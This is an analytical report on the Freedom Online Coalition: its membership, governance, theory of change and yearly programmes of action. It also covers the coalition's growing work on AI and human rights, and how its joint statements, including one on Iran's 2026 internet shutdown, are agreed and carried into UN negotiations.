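# The Freedom Online Coalition: strategy, theory of change and programmes of action

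## What the coalition is and how it expects to have an effect

The Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) is a voluntary group of 41 governments that work together to protect human rights on the internet and in the use of digital technologies. Its founding principle is that people have the same rights online as offline. Only governments can be full members, though companies, researchers and civil society groups advise them. The coalition mostly produces joint statements, sets of principles and shared talking points, which member governments take into the United Nations and other international bodies. It has no court and does not make law.

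### Founders, members and bodies

The coalition began in December 2011 at a conference in The Hague hosted by the Dutch foreign minister, Uri Rosenthal. The Arab Spring was less than a year old. Protesters had used social media to organise, and authoritarian governments were responding with censorship, surveillance and blocked platforms, according to DFRLab's *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition*, a 2022 primer from a research unit of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, had been promising since a speech in January 2010 to seek partner governments on internet freedom. In the coalition's founding declaration, *Freedom Online: Joint Action for Free Expression on the Internet*, the signatories expressed concern about illicit monitoring, filtering, hacking, the arrest of users, and complete shutdowns of internet and mobile networks.

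The coalition's own sources give different numbers of founding governments. Its account of the conference gives 15, while *10 Years On* (Freedom Online Coalition, 2021), a stocktaking report by its secretariat, gives 13. The April 2026 *Fact Sheet* (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026) lists 41 members by name, with Taiwan as an observer. More than half of the members are European, five are Latin American and four are African (Cabo Verde, Ghana, Kenya and Tunisia). The total was 42 in December 2024 and fell when the United States, a founder, notified the coalition of its withdrawal in February 2026 (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026).

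The coalition has very little formal power. It is not a legal entity, and the 2021 stocktaking report describes its informality as a deliberate choice to keep the group nimble. Members take on no new legal duties by joining. Under the Freedom Online Coalition's *Terms of Reference*, which they adopted in August 2023, they commit to uphold the human rights treaties they have already joined and make additional political promises. One is to provide money "when feasible", so there are no compulsory dues. Eight governments, including the United States, contributed to the secretariat's 2022–2023 budget, which DFRLab put at just over $625,000 in 2022.

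The only formal penalty is expulsion. The Chair or the Steering Committee can call for a review of a member's conduct, and the member can reply. The committee can then recommend expulsion to the other governments, who may object. As of 2022 the coalition had never used this procedure. Members seem to prefer little enforcement. Almost all of the 30 member governments replied to a survey for a five-year review, and they overwhelmingly favoured duties such as attending the annual conference over periodic checks on whether members were keeping their commitments. The coalition's *Looking Back to Move Ahead* (2016), which reports the survey, also records a strong minority who wanted an internal way to raise concerns about one another.

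Four bodies run the coalition. The Chair is a member government that leads the coalition for a year, renewable once, and draws up its programme; Switzerland holds the post in 2026. The Steering Committee advises the Chair and helps deliver the programme. It consists of governments that volunteer, up to a third of the membership, plus the previous and incoming Chairs. The Support Unit is the secretariat. In 2022 it had a staff of three under the executive director of Global Partners Digital, a London company that also works on digital rights. The Advisory Network, which dates from 2018, consists of people from civil society, business, universities and technical organisations who advise the governments independently but do not make the coalition's decisions.

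### Three working methods

Members agree in the Terms of Reference to prioritise three ways of working. The first is sharing information and knowledge through monitoring and research, the exchange of good practice, and calls at which officials learn about a topic. The second is diplomatic coordination, which covers developing joint positions and responding quickly together to human rights violations. The third is advocacy, in which members publish statements, speak in international forums, hold events and make joint demarches (formal approaches by several governments to another).

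A joint statement therefore involves two of the three methods, since members agree on the position through coordination and publish it as advocacy. None of the three includes checking members' own behaviour. Governments instead promise to report on themselves through existing channels such as the Universal Periodic Review, the UN Human Rights Council's regular examination of each state's record. They may also hold peer-learning sessions about their successes and difficulties, with minutes that stay private unless the participants decide otherwise.

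### The chain from wording to conduct

A theory of change is an account of how an organisation expects its activities to produce the results it wants. The Freedom Online Coalition appears to have published nothing under that name. Its *Underpinning Documents* page lists only declarations, recommendations, terms of reference, a yearly programme and the 2016 review. The closest equivalent is a sentence in the Terms of Reference, repeated in *Aims and Priorities*, according to which members try to keep policymakers' attention on internet freedom to "drive concrete policy changes" and hope to shape global norms, meaning shared expectations about how states and companies should behave.

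That sentence gives the start and the end but few of the steps between them. Those steps are scattered across the founding declaration, the 2016 review, the 2021 stocktaking report, the Terms of Reference and the papers for 2026, so the chain that follows is a reconstruction. Governments agree on wording. Members reuse it in their national positions, and their diplomats work together to get it into UN texts. People from outside government improve the wording and give it legitimacy. The resulting norm then changes what states and companies do.

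**Agreeing on wording.** The coalition states this link explicitly. Its 2016 review recommended that members concentrate on shaping global norms on human rights online "through joint statements", and its Terms of Reference include developing joint positions as part of coordination. If the link holds, members should be able to agree on matters where governments really differ, in language specific enough for a reader to tell when a government is breaking it. Signatures alone are a poor test of this, because all members will sign a text that repeats what they have already accepted in a treaty, but it will give them nothing new to promote elsewhere. No coalition text resolves the trade-off between attracting more signatories, which gives a statement more weight, and including contested language, which makes governments less likely to sign.

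The coalition also says that members reuse its statements, though its documents differ in how ambitious the uses they describe are. According to the fact sheet, statements set out joint positions for diplomatic advocacy, for shaping national policy and for coordination between ministries. According to the coalition's *Our Mission*, members use the statements to make their positions more visible and as the basis for advocacy in multilateral forums.

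The 2021 stocktaking report makes a narrower claim, the only one of these that the coalition presents as already observed. The Freedom Online Coalition reported that, apart from any "broader normative value", the statements had helped individual members frame their own positions, inform diplomatic interventions and, "in some cases", coordinate better between ministries. This is plausible, because a foreign ministry asked for its view on surveillance or artificial intelligence has to agree on that view with colleagues in the interior, justice or digital ministry, and a text that dozens of governments have already accepted can give them a starting point. The statements could help members in this way even if the coalition had never persuaded anyone outside it. But the report gives no examples, so the claim rests on the secretariat's own account.

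Better evidence that coalition statements influence members would be distinctive phrases from a statement appearing in members' digital strategies, ministers' speeches and draft resolutions. The phrases would have to appear only after the statement, and more often among members than among similar governments outside the coalition. Republication is much weaker evidence. Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, posted a coalition text on its site as *Freedom Online Coalition issues joint statement* (2024), which shows that the ministry circulates such texts but not whether Canada's position would have been different without them.

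The Freedom Online Coalition's *Program of Action 2026* (2025), which sets the year's priorities, includes an objective to embed human rights in UN processes and "relevant UN-resolutions". It also calls for members to bring existing coalition principles into national, regional and multilateral policy discussions. Together, these aims suggest that the coalition expects to change resolutions by getting its own wording into them, though this is an inference.

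**Coordinated diplomacy.** The coalition's forty-one governments are about a fifth of the UN's membership, so repeating agreed language among themselves cannot be enough. They coordinate through diplomatic networks, groups of members' diplomats in Geneva, New York, Paris and Vienna who meet around important sessions, compare positions and plan what to say. One government may then speak for several. On 14 March 2025, Estonia spoke in a general debate at the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of the members that had signed a joint text about declining internet freedom. Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs published that text as *HRC58* (2025). The programme for 2026 adds shared talking points.

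The coalition says that coordination makes members' responses more visible and amplifies their individual statements. The further step, that this visibility influences governments outside the coalition, is an inference. That influence presumably depends on the coalition's insistence on "cross-regional" diplomacy. DFRLab found that members had worried from the beginning about looking like a club of Western countries lecturing everyone else, and a demand from Ghana or Mongolia is harder to dismiss on those grounds than one from Sweden.

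If coordination works, members should defend the same paragraphs in a negotiation and give the same reasons for them, and some non-members should adopt their position, particularly in regions where a member has lobbied. Much of this would happen in private, and the primer notes that the results may not always be publicly evident. A thin public record should therefore lower confidence in this link only a little, but the privacy also lets the coalition claim successes that outsiders cannot check.

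**Outside participation.** The third priority of the 2026 programme is to demonstrate how "inclusive participation enhances legitimacy and outcomes in digital policymaking". The wording assumes that participation has these effects, and members seem to agree. In February 2026, Switzerland proposed a statement with input from both governments and the Advisory Network, ahead of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The minutes, the Freedom Online Coalition's *Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #2 2026* (2026), record that members broadly welcomed the idea and thought this approach would strengthen the coalition's message.

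Better content and greater legitimacy could each occur without the other. If outsiders improve the content, drafts should change after they comment, and the changes should be traceable to their knowledge of the technology or of conditions in a particular country. If they add legitimacy, the organisations that took part should later cite and defend the text, and hesitant governments should find it easier to accept.

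Consultation can also weaken the coalition's legitimacy. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance in 2013, a coalition working group called An Internet Free and Secure got governments and civil society to discuss the subject seriously. Member governments paid little attention to its recommendations, and according to DFRLab some civil society participants were left disillusioned with the whole coalition. Consultation probably adds legitimacy only when the people consulted can see that governments used what they said.

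The coalition's texts are thinnest on how norms change what governments do. The coalition's declared purpose is to shape norms so that governments uphold rights online, but none of the texts used for this reconstruction explains how a norm without legal force would get a government to do something it would otherwise refuse to do. Some plausible mechanisms can be inferred. Officials may dislike embarrassment before their peers, domestic critics may cite commitments a government has signed, and legislators may borrow the wording when they write a law.

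The founding declaration is more concrete about companies. Its signatories committed to engaging with technology businesses and encouraging them to adopt policies on the export of technology for repressive ends, demands for personal data for political purposes, and the illegitimate blocking of content. In 2021 the coalition set up a Silicon Valley Working Group to stay in contact with the industry. Here governments try to persuade firms directly, which could work even if no global norm ever formed.

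If norms change conduct, states should shut down networks less often and limit surveillance more tightly, and companies should adopt new rules on exports and refuse more improper requests. These changes should come after the norm, and ideally the people making them would cite it as a reason. Although members have made explicit promises, comparing them with other countries would be misleading. Membership is open to states with good human rights records, and the Support Unit assesses each applicant's record using sources such as Freedom House's reports. Members should therefore look better than non-members even if the coalition has no effect. Much better evidence would be a government that changed a practice after signing a statement against it, or an applicant that reformed a law in order to join.

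Some of the coalition's work helps activists directly, whether or not anyone agrees on a norm. The founding declaration also promised political and financial support for people exercising their rights in repressive environments. In 2012 the coalition launched a fund for this, the Digital Defenders Partnership, which had a budget of €3.5 million through 2023.

Members also disagree about how many steps in the chain must work for the coalition to succeed. DFRLab found that some would consider it a success if it helped governments coordinate their responses behind the scenes. By that standard, its work could be worthwhile even if the last step never happened. Others wanted more forceful public rebukes of governments that restrict the internet, or wanted more countries to adopt a shared vision grounded in international human rights law. The question is still open. At the February 2026 meeting,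 Switzerland proposed using the coalition's fifteenth anniversary, in December, to clarify its future "value proposition".

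## Choosing priorities: strategy documents, yearly programmes and the turn to AI

The coalition sets its direction through a few long-lasting declarations and sets of recommendations, and through the Chair's yearly Programme of Action. It does not appear to have a current multi-year strategy with targets.

### The long-lived documents

The founding declaration of 2011 sets out the Freedom Online Coalition's basic commitments. In 2014, during Estonia's first turn as Chair, members adopted the Tallinn Agenda, a set of recommendations that the Coalition still treats as guiding principles for members' work. Ministers marked the tenth anniversary in December 2021 with the Helsinki Declaration, which reaffirmed earlier promises. The Ottawa Agenda followed, after consultations in Canada and six world regions. The Coalition presents it as a replacement for the Tallinn Agenda, but the Terms of Reference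 adopted by the Freedom Online Coalition (2023) list both agendas among its foundational documents.

The San José Statement and Work Plan of 2016, which came out of the five-year review, was the closest the coalition has come to a longer-term plan. It had 11 goals, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Strategic Review Outcomes by the Numbers*. Six of them concerned an overhaul of the coalition's own structures and procedures. The coalition wanted every member to take part in consultations on that overhaul, which was a measurable target but only an internal one. The 2023 Terms of Reference do not include the plan in their list of foundational documents, and it seems to have had no successor.

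Continuity depends instead on coordination among the outgoing, current and incoming Chairs, and on the Support Unit, which stays in place. Task forces can outlast a Chair's term, but only if the Steering Committee renews their mandates at the end of each calendar year.

Yearly rotation lets the coalition use what each Chair is good at. Estonia made digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange, a separate goal in 2025 and had a set of principles ready by October. Switzerland chaired the coalition in the year the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva, so it could coordinate members' diplomats in its own country. In October 2025 members of the Advisory Network recommended matching the programme to the incoming Chair's strengths.

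The drawback of yearly programmes is that few international norms take shape within twelve months. Digital public infrastructure was one of three goals in 2025 but only an item within a goal in 2026, just when the new principles needed promoting. Estonia partly made up for this by offering to keep leading that work after its term ended. The Advisory Network has also asked for more continuity between Chairs, which is hard to provide when each programme is tailored to a new Chair.

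### How the 2026 programme came about

Switzerland began shaping the programme before it formally bid for the Chair. At a Steering Committee meeting on 30 September 2025, it suggested continuing work on WSIS+20 (the UN's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society), engaging on AI and putting the multistakeholder approach into practice. The minutes, the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #9 2025* (2026), also show that governments can agree informally on who chairs next. Luxembourg preferred 2027, when Switzerland had other commitments, so Switzerland offered to go first.

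On 10 October members met in Tallinn to discuss a paper on priorities. They split into three groups, one on UN and other governance processes, one on artificial intelligence and one on multistakeholder approaches. The final programme has no separate heading for AI, which is one of several topics under the second goal, on challenges to internet freedom. The Coalition's summary of the meeting, *FOC Strategy and Coordination Meeting and Ministerial Meeting* (2025), gives no reason for the change. But Switzerland had told the meeting that its team was small and that other members needed to lead on information integrity, internet shutdowns and freedom online, none of which had a group of its own.

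Members also asked who would do the work. Estonia said that turning proposals into concrete leadership was a recurring difficulty. Switzerland, Czechia and others broadly supported the direction but wanted the programme to be more specific about priorities and who was responsible for action.

The Advisory Network had until 31 October to send the incoming Chair its suggestions, and Support Unit staff worked on the text with Swiss officials in Geneva in mid-November. The Steering Committee had until 5 December to approve it. The text then went to all members under an expedited silence procedure, which gives governments five working days to object in writing instead of the usual fifteen calendar days. Members had already been able to comment on a draft, so the shorter period may have made little difference, but a foreign ministry that had to consult several other departments would have struggled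 to raise a new objection in a week.

The programme was launched twice, first at the handover between Chairs in December 2025 (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026) and again at an online event on 4 February. *Launch of the 2026 Programme of Action* (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026) describes the online event as a chance to outline "pathways for implementation". By then Switzerland had chaired the Coalition for five weeks and was still looking for governments to lead particular activities.

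That search had begun in October, when the committee asked interested members to contact Switzerland (Freedom Online Coalition, *Minutes FOC Steering Committee 10 30 October 2025*, 2026). In December the Support Unit explained that the Chair takes on any activity that no other government does. The only offers by then were from Estonia, to lead on DPI, and Luxembourg, to support work on information integrity (Freedom Online Coalition, *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #11 2025*, 2025).

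Members made more offers in January, most of them modest. The Netherlands said it would check whether it had the capacity to work on WSIS+20 follow-up, and suggested updating the coalition's guidance on network shutdowns. The United Kingdom was interested in supporting multistakeholder work, and Sweden was willing to collaborate with members attending the same events. The Freedom Online Coalition's minutes, *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #1 2026* (2026), record no offer to lead the third goal, on multistakeholder approaches, which contains more activities than either of the others. That goal presumably stayed with Switzerland, which had warned in October about its limited capacity.

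### What the 2026 programme contains

The programme has three goals and 14 activities. The first, with four activities, is to strengthen the coalition's engagement in global digital governance, including the follow-up to WSIS+20 and the UN dialogue on AI. The second, also with four, is to address challenges to internet freedom and "digital resilience". The third, with six, is to make multistakeholder approaches work in practice, especially for governments and groups from the Global South.

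None of the 14 activities has a deadline, a numerical target or a named government in charge. Typical ones are to "amplify the FOC's diplomatic voice" through statements and shared talking points, and to strengthen cross-regional learning. Some refer to events with known dates, such as sessions of the Human Rights Council, which gives members a rough timetable. But the Freedom Online Coalition could truthfully report most of the activities as carried out after holding a single webinar on each.

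The programme is vague for practical reasons. It is a consensus document, so one government could block a target it disliked, and Switzerland could not name leads who had not yet come forward. By late February Switzerland had also finished more detailed workplans for the diplomatic networks in Geneva and New York, which set out priorities, activities and ways of coordinating. The Support Unit sent these workplans to the Steering Committee with the minutes. They may contain the dates and names that the public programme lacks.

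The coalition requires more precision from its task forces, whose mandates must include at least one "concrete and actionable diplomatic goal" under the Terms of Reference. The programme could meet a similar standard without becoming rigid. For example, one of its activities is to promote the use of existing outputs such as the DPI principles. The coalition could name there the government that will collect examples and set a target for how many of the 26 members that endorsed the principles should be applying them at home by December.

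The Terms of Reference also require the Support Unit to report each year on the programme's progress, but do not explicitly require the report to be public. The Freedom Online Coalition (2024) published one for 2023, organised around outputs such as statements, endorsements and submissions. WORLD's *Freedom Online Coalition releases 2023 end-of-year report* (2024), a short item from an American Christian news outlet, describes the coalition's work mainly in terms of documents and statements.

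No equivalent for 2025 appears to be public. The closest substitute is the review of the year in the December 2025 minutes, where Estonia pointed to greater visibility, learning calls and regional dialogues in Taiwan, Zambia and Brazil. The Support Unit added that outsiders had responded well to the work on WSIS+20. The review describes what the coalition did, but because the programme had no targets, neither the review nor a formal report could show whether the coalition had done enough.

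### How AI entered the programme

The coalition issued its first statement on AI in November 2020, well before the recent programmes. It lists AI's human rights implications among the themes of past programmes but does not say which years. Canada, which chaired the coalition in 2022, later cited the coalition's part in shaping UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, according to the programme note for the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Open Forum #109 Leveraging the FOC at International Organizations* (2023).

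The changes are easier to follow from 2023 onwards. The 2023 row is based on WORLD's summary of the end-of-year report, and the other rows are based on the coalition's own statements of its priorities.

| Year and Chair | Place of AI | Place of internet freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, United States | Safeguards for AI, one of four themes | Themes of countering authoritarianism and promoting freedom of information |
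| 2024, Netherlands | Named beside the internet in the priority on governance | A priority of its own |
| 2025, Estonia | Part of the goal on governing digital technologies | One activity within that same goal |
| 2026, Switzerland | Part of the goals on global governance and on internet freedom | A goal of its own |

Internet freedom was no longer a separate goal in the Freedom Online Coalition's 2025 programme, but AI did not replace it. The other two goals that year were digital inclusion, with DPI as its centrepiece, and engagement with the Global South. Switzerland then restored internet freedom as a goal while giving AI more space. The 2025 programme mentions AI twice and the 2026 programme nine times, four of them in the name of the UN Global Dialogue. Each programme mentions internet shutdowns twice. These counts don't measure staff time, but they are consistent with AI gaining space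 in the text without displacing internet freedom.

### From repression abroad to government use at home

The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020), issued on behalf of 32 countries, stayed close to the coalition's original concerns. It focused mainly on governments that use AI for repression, through facial recognition, unlawful surveillance and automated censorship. It called on states to refrain from such uses, as Media Rights Agenda's *FOC Calls on Governments to Refrain from the use of AI Systems* reports. A member with a reasonable human rights record could sign the statement and assume that it applied mostly to other governments.

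The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* (2024) covers how governments design, buy, use and retire AI systems, including in ordinary public services. According to a summary in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, it asks governments to assess and monitor high-risk systems, disclose risks to the public, provide remedies for people who are harmed, train staff and buy systems securely. AGORA's summary, *Freedom Online Coalition Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* (2024), calls some of these requirements, though none is binding. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, announced the statement at a UN side event in September 2024, less than a year and a half before the United States left the coalition.

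The coalition launched its third text, the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), on 25 June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, in Lillestrøm, Norway. The signatories wrote that developments since 2020 had increased "the scale and urgency" of the risks. They broadened the audience again, calling on companies and other groups as well as governments to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The main themes, according to *A Milestone for Human Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), were transparency, accountability, gender equity and the protection of marginalised groups. ICNL also describes the statement as a landmark, but it is not a neutral observer because it co-leads the coalition's AI task force.

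Support for the 2025 statement was narrower. The signatories issued it in their own names, a form that the Terms of Reference reserve for cases where consensus fails. The launch transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025), records 21 endorsing countries, and ICNL later counted 24, a little over half of the membership. In October 2025, Advisory Network members observed that governments were finding it harder to reach consensus and suggested that supportive governments could take up the network's advice individually.

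Estonia developed the DPI principles in a similar way. It circulated successive drafts to members over the summer of 2025, opened a public consultation and drew on advice from the Advisory Network, which it called invaluable. The coalition launched the principles at a ministerial meeting in Tallinn on 9 October with the endorsement of 26 members and one observer. The Estonian programme warned that a government that builds digital identity or payment systems without safeguards can exclude people, discriminate against them or put them under surveillance. As more governments build AI into these systems, the coalition's work on DPI overlaps with its work on AI. In February 2026 the coalition held a session on governing AI within DPI at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where speakers called for human oversight and ways to review automated decisions.

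### What the AI task force is for

The Task Force on AI and Human Rights (TFAIR) does much of the coalition's work on AI between statements. Germany, the Netherlands and ICNL co-lead it, and in December 2025 members renewed its mandate for 2026. The draft mandate had three main goals: promoting the coalition's ideas on AI at international events, coordinating diplomats so that outside groups could take part in the UN Global Dialogue, and teaching member governments how AI affects human rights. The second comes closest to the concrete diplomatic goal that the Terms of Reference require, because an observer could check afterwards which groups took part.

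In June 2023 the task force was exploring a "coordinated action tool" for responding to misuses of AI, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Strategy and Coordination Meeting Report* (2023). The main goals in the draft mandate for 2026 do not include this tool. In December 2025 the Steering Committee discussed whether to go ahead with an AI tracker and left the question to the task force.

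The task force's learning calls may be more useful than they sound. In February 2026 it brought in speakers from two bodies that write international technical standards. The Netherlands reported afterwards that engineers and human rights specialists often work in different "languages", and that standards are useful guidance but no substitute for binding law. Diplomats who understand this should be better prepared when a standards body makes a choice that looks purely technical, for example about biometric systems.

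### Has AI displaced internet freedom?

Public records suggest that the coalition has mostly added AI to its older work. In the week of the 2025 AI statement, it also scheduled a statement on preventing internet shutdowns during armed conflict, according to *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #6 2025* (Freedom Online Coalition, 2025). Its first statement of 2026 was about shutdowns in Iran. The 2026 training plan, in *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #2 2026* (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026), had one session on shutdowns and digital repression, one on AI and one on multistakeholder methods.

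The task forces suggest the opposite. In 2023 the coalition had one task force on AI and another on internet shutdowns, which the United Kingdom led with two non-governmental groups, Access Now and the Global Network Initiative. The minutes from early 2026 report new activities and a renewed mandate for the AI group, but mention the shutdowns group only as the source of older guidance that needed updating. Switzerland said in January, though, that better tools and preparation for shutdowns would be a priority for the year.

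The best argument for the shift to AI is timing. The UN was setting up its first global forum on AI governance in 2026, and human rights language is easier to get into a new process at the start than to add later. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) covers the statement the coalition issued for the July meeting. AI is also changing the problems the coalition began with, since it lets a government monitor and censor far more speech with far fewer officials. Advisory Network members argued that linking human rights to development, through work on AI, data and DPI, would make the agenda more appealing outside the West.

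But the coalition's original concern, restrictions on internet freedom, is getting worse. Freedom House, whose ratings the coalition uses to assess applicants, reports in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) that governments "across the ideological spectrum" are creating new barriers to information and expression online. Few other groups of governments have internet freedom as their main purpose, while AI governance has many forums, including the Council of Europe, which has a treaty on AI. AI governance also has no natural boundary as a subject. When the Steering Committee discussed the task force's mandate, Luxembourg wanted it to consider AI's social and economic effects, which are important but only distantly related to censorship and shutdowns.

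The case for the coalition's AI work therefore seems strongest on surveillance, censorship and governments' own use of AI, where the coalition has a decade of relevant experience. The case is weaker on AI governance in general, where a small secretariat and a few willing governments would have to cover a broad field in which others have more staff and, in the Council of Europe's case, legal force.

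### The fifteenth anniversary and 2027

In its February plan, Switzerland proposed that the anniversary produce a multistakeholder statement and a "practical mechanism", which might include tools, guidance, training or routes to funding. Steering Committee members liked the idea but wanted it to address the future of internet freedom as well as who takes part in decisions.

By April the plan had changed. The Freedom Online Coalition's *15th Year Anniversary* page promises a statement on the state of internet freedom and digital rights, which is close to what members had asked for. It replaces the mechanism with a set of "practical resources" for members and does not mention funding. To shape both, the coalition scheduled an online public consultation and regional dialogues in Abidjan on 15 April, in Lusaka on 7 May and at a European internet governance meeting on 27 May. It planned to launch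 the results at its last strategy meeting of the year, in December. As of 5 December it did not appear to have published either.

The coalition also does not appear to have announced a Chair or a programme for 2027, although Luxembourg said in September 2025 that 2027 would suit it as Chair. This is only slightly late by the coalition's standards, since the Steering Committee had not yet approved the 2026 programme on 4 December 2025.

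## Agreeing a statement and carrying it into UN negotiations

### From proposal to agreed text

Any member government or the Advisory Network can propose a coalition statement by sending a written justification to the Chair or the Support Unit. The Chair decides whether to go ahead. Under the Freedom Online Coalition's Terms of Reference, the Chair then assigns the drafting to a member, which tries to produce a text within thirty days. The Steering Committee has seven days to comment before the draft goes to all members, though the lead drafter can send it to both at once to save time.

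The last stage is the silence procedure, in which the coalition adopts the text unless a member objects within fifteen calendar days, or five working days if the Steering Committee expedites it. A government that objects must give its reasons to whoever started the procedure. Observers, such as Taiwan, cannot object. The whole process takes more than seven weeks if the drafter uses the full thirty days, but the coalition could adopt a finished draft in about two weeks.

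Governments may exchange several versions of a statement. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Minutes FOC Steering Committee 5 May 2025* (2025) records that the lead authors were about to send members a second draft of that year's AI statement for "redlines", or marked-up changes. The coalition launched the statement in June.

The silence procedure makes adoption easier because a government that has not made up its mind counts as agreeing. That helps a group whose members include small foreign ministries with few people working on digital policy. It also makes a consensus statement weak evidence of how strongly any one government supports it.

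If a proposal fails, the Steering Committee can put it to a secret vote of all members. At least half must vote, and two-thirds of those voting must approve. With 41 members, 14 votes could in theory be enough. The rules also provide another option for statements.

### Consensus or opt-in

When members cannot agree, the lead drafter can invite governments to sign individually. The coalition then publishes an opt-in statement on behalf of the governments it lists. Under this procedure, a government that does not reply is left off the list. A government may therefore be missing because it objected, because its ministries were slow to clear the text, or because nobody there took much interest.

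A consensus text has the backing of every member, but one government can hold out until the others drop a sentence. In December 2024 the coalition issued a statement on behalf of all 42 members about the UN's work with non-governmental groups (Global Affairs Canada, *Freedom Online Coalition issues joint statement on the future of the multistakeholder*, 2024). The statement supported open, multistakeholder governance of digital technologies. Agreement was presumably easier because every member already promises to preserve and strengthen the multistakeholder model when it joins.

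An opt-in statement can keep a sentence that one government would have blocked, but diplomats cannot then present it as the coalition's common position. The list of signatories also makes disagreement visible. The 2025 AI statement, which 24 countries endorsed, had this weakness. Broad support probably matters more when members want to establish a general principle at the UN, while clear wording matters more when they want to condemn a particular government quickly.

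### The Iran statement of February 2026

Protests began in Iran in late December 2025, and on 8 January 2026 the authorities shut down almost all internet and communications services. Switzerland drafted a response, which the Freedom Online Coalition published on 4 February as the *Joint Statement on Internet Shutdowns in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The statement describes the shutdown as contrary to Iran's obligations on free expression, assembly and association under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It also says the shutdown provided cover for a crackdown on peaceful demonstrators, and calls on Iran to restore full access immediately.

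The Terms of Reference allow statements about a particular country only in exceptional cases. The violations must be repeated and publicly documented, and the Chair must judge that a timely public response is imperative. The lead drafter must allow reasonable time for consultation, announce the expected publication date and keep members informed about who has signed. That last duty suggests that each member can choose whether to sign such a statement.

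Switzerland seems to have gone straight to opt-in. According to the Freedom Online Coalition's January minutes, all members had the draft by 28 January and could sign until 2 February. The minutes do not mention an attempt at consensus, which would have had little chance of success. Armenia told the Steering Committee that it could not join country-specific statements and would stay out of this one. Armenia borders Iran, but it described its position as general.

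Other members raised smaller points. British officials were concerned about one phrase, though the United Kingdom later signed. The Netherlands asked how many signatures the statement needed, and the Support Unit replied that past practice was to recommend at least half of the members. The Terms of Reference contain no such threshold, so a future Chair could presumably set this custom aside.

Twenty-six members signed, along with Taiwan as an observer. The coalition still had 42 members on the day of publication because, according to its later announcement, the United States did not give notice of its withdrawal until 10 February. The 26 signatories were 62 per cent of the membership and exceeded the customary minimum of 21 by five.

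Support was much less evenly spread across regions. Twenty of the 26 signatories were European. None of the four African members signed, and only two of the five Latin American members did, Chile and Costa Rica. Japan signed, but South Korea, Mongolia and the Maldives did not. This is a problem for a coalition that relies on cross-regional support to answer the charge that it is a Western club. However, Italy, Norway and Spain did not sign either, and slow clearance is at least as likely to explain the absences as disagreement. The statement stayed open for more signatures after publication.

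The coalition used to be more reluctant to single out countries. In 2021 its secretariat reported an internal policy of "non-selectivity on country-specific statements". It did not define the phrase, which in UN diplomacy usually means holding every country to the same standard. The recent statements it listed all addressed themes such as disinformation and cybersecurity laws. By 2022 the coalition had issued a statement about shutdowns in Iran, which it now cites as an example of its country-specific work. The Terms of Reference with the exceptional-case rule followed in 2023.

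That rule allows statements about individual countries, but the coalition can still be selective about which ones it criticises. At the January meeting Switzerland referred to recent shutdowns in both Uganda and Iran, but no draft statement on Uganda appears in the January or February minutes. There may have been good reasons for this, such as the scale of the killing in Iran. Still, the rule leaves the choice largely to the Chair, and a government the coalition criticises can point to others it has not criticised.

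Committee members also discussed forms of practical help for Iranians that do not require dozens of governments to agree on wording. Estonia mentioned its contribution to the Open Technology Fund, which supports internet access in autocratic countries. Luxembourg recommended a policy brief by WITNESS, a human rights organisation, on satellites that connect directly to phones.

### How wording reaches a negotiation

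A coalition statement has no formal standing in a UN negotiation. The coalition has no seat there, so a delegation that wants the statement's wording in a resolution must propose it as its own and persuade other delegations to accept it. The diplomatic networks are meant to get several delegations to do this together.

The Chair leads each network, sometimes with a second government, with help from the Support Unit. The Geneva network covers the Human Rights Council and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Diplomats in New York follow the General Assembly.

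The Geneva network met on 19 February 2026, shortly before a session of the Human Rights Council. Switzerland presented its priorities, Advisory Network members described emerging problems, and the UN human rights office gave a briefing. Participants suggested joint statements for the Council's June–July session and joint work at the ITU's next plenipotentiary conference, in Doha. According to the Freedom Online Coalition's February minutes, members also planned to use the network to collect more signatures for the Iran statement. In March Switzerland planned to bring Geneva diplomats together with officials from capitals, who usually send the diplomats their negotiating instructions.

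One member can also speak for the others at the Human Rights Council, as Estonia did in June 2019 and Germany in March 2020. A speech puts the coalition's position on the record, but it can change a resolution only if a delegation takes up the point in the negotiation.

The coalition can also contribute before governments begin drafting. In 2022 Canada, then the Chair, asked the coalition's task forces and its Silicon Valley Working Group to prepare submissions for the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted in 2024. Each group brought together governments and Advisory Network members, according to the coalition's submission. Contributing early probably gave those members more influence than commenting on a nearly finished text would have.

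Wording can also move from UN texts into coalition statements. The Iran statement welcomed a resolution that the Human Rights Council had already adopted, and Sweden wanted the coalition's language to be consistent with UN processes. A phrase that appears in both a coalition statement and a UN text is therefore weak evidence of the coalition's influence unless the coalition used it first.

### What the Advisory Network can do

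The Advisory Network has up to 30 participants, who may be individuals or organisations. They serve two-year terms and can serve two in a row, but they have to reapply for the second. The Support Unit runs an open application process, tries to balance regions, genders and types of organisation, and then notifies the Steering Committee of the result. Participants elect up to three co-chairs each year.

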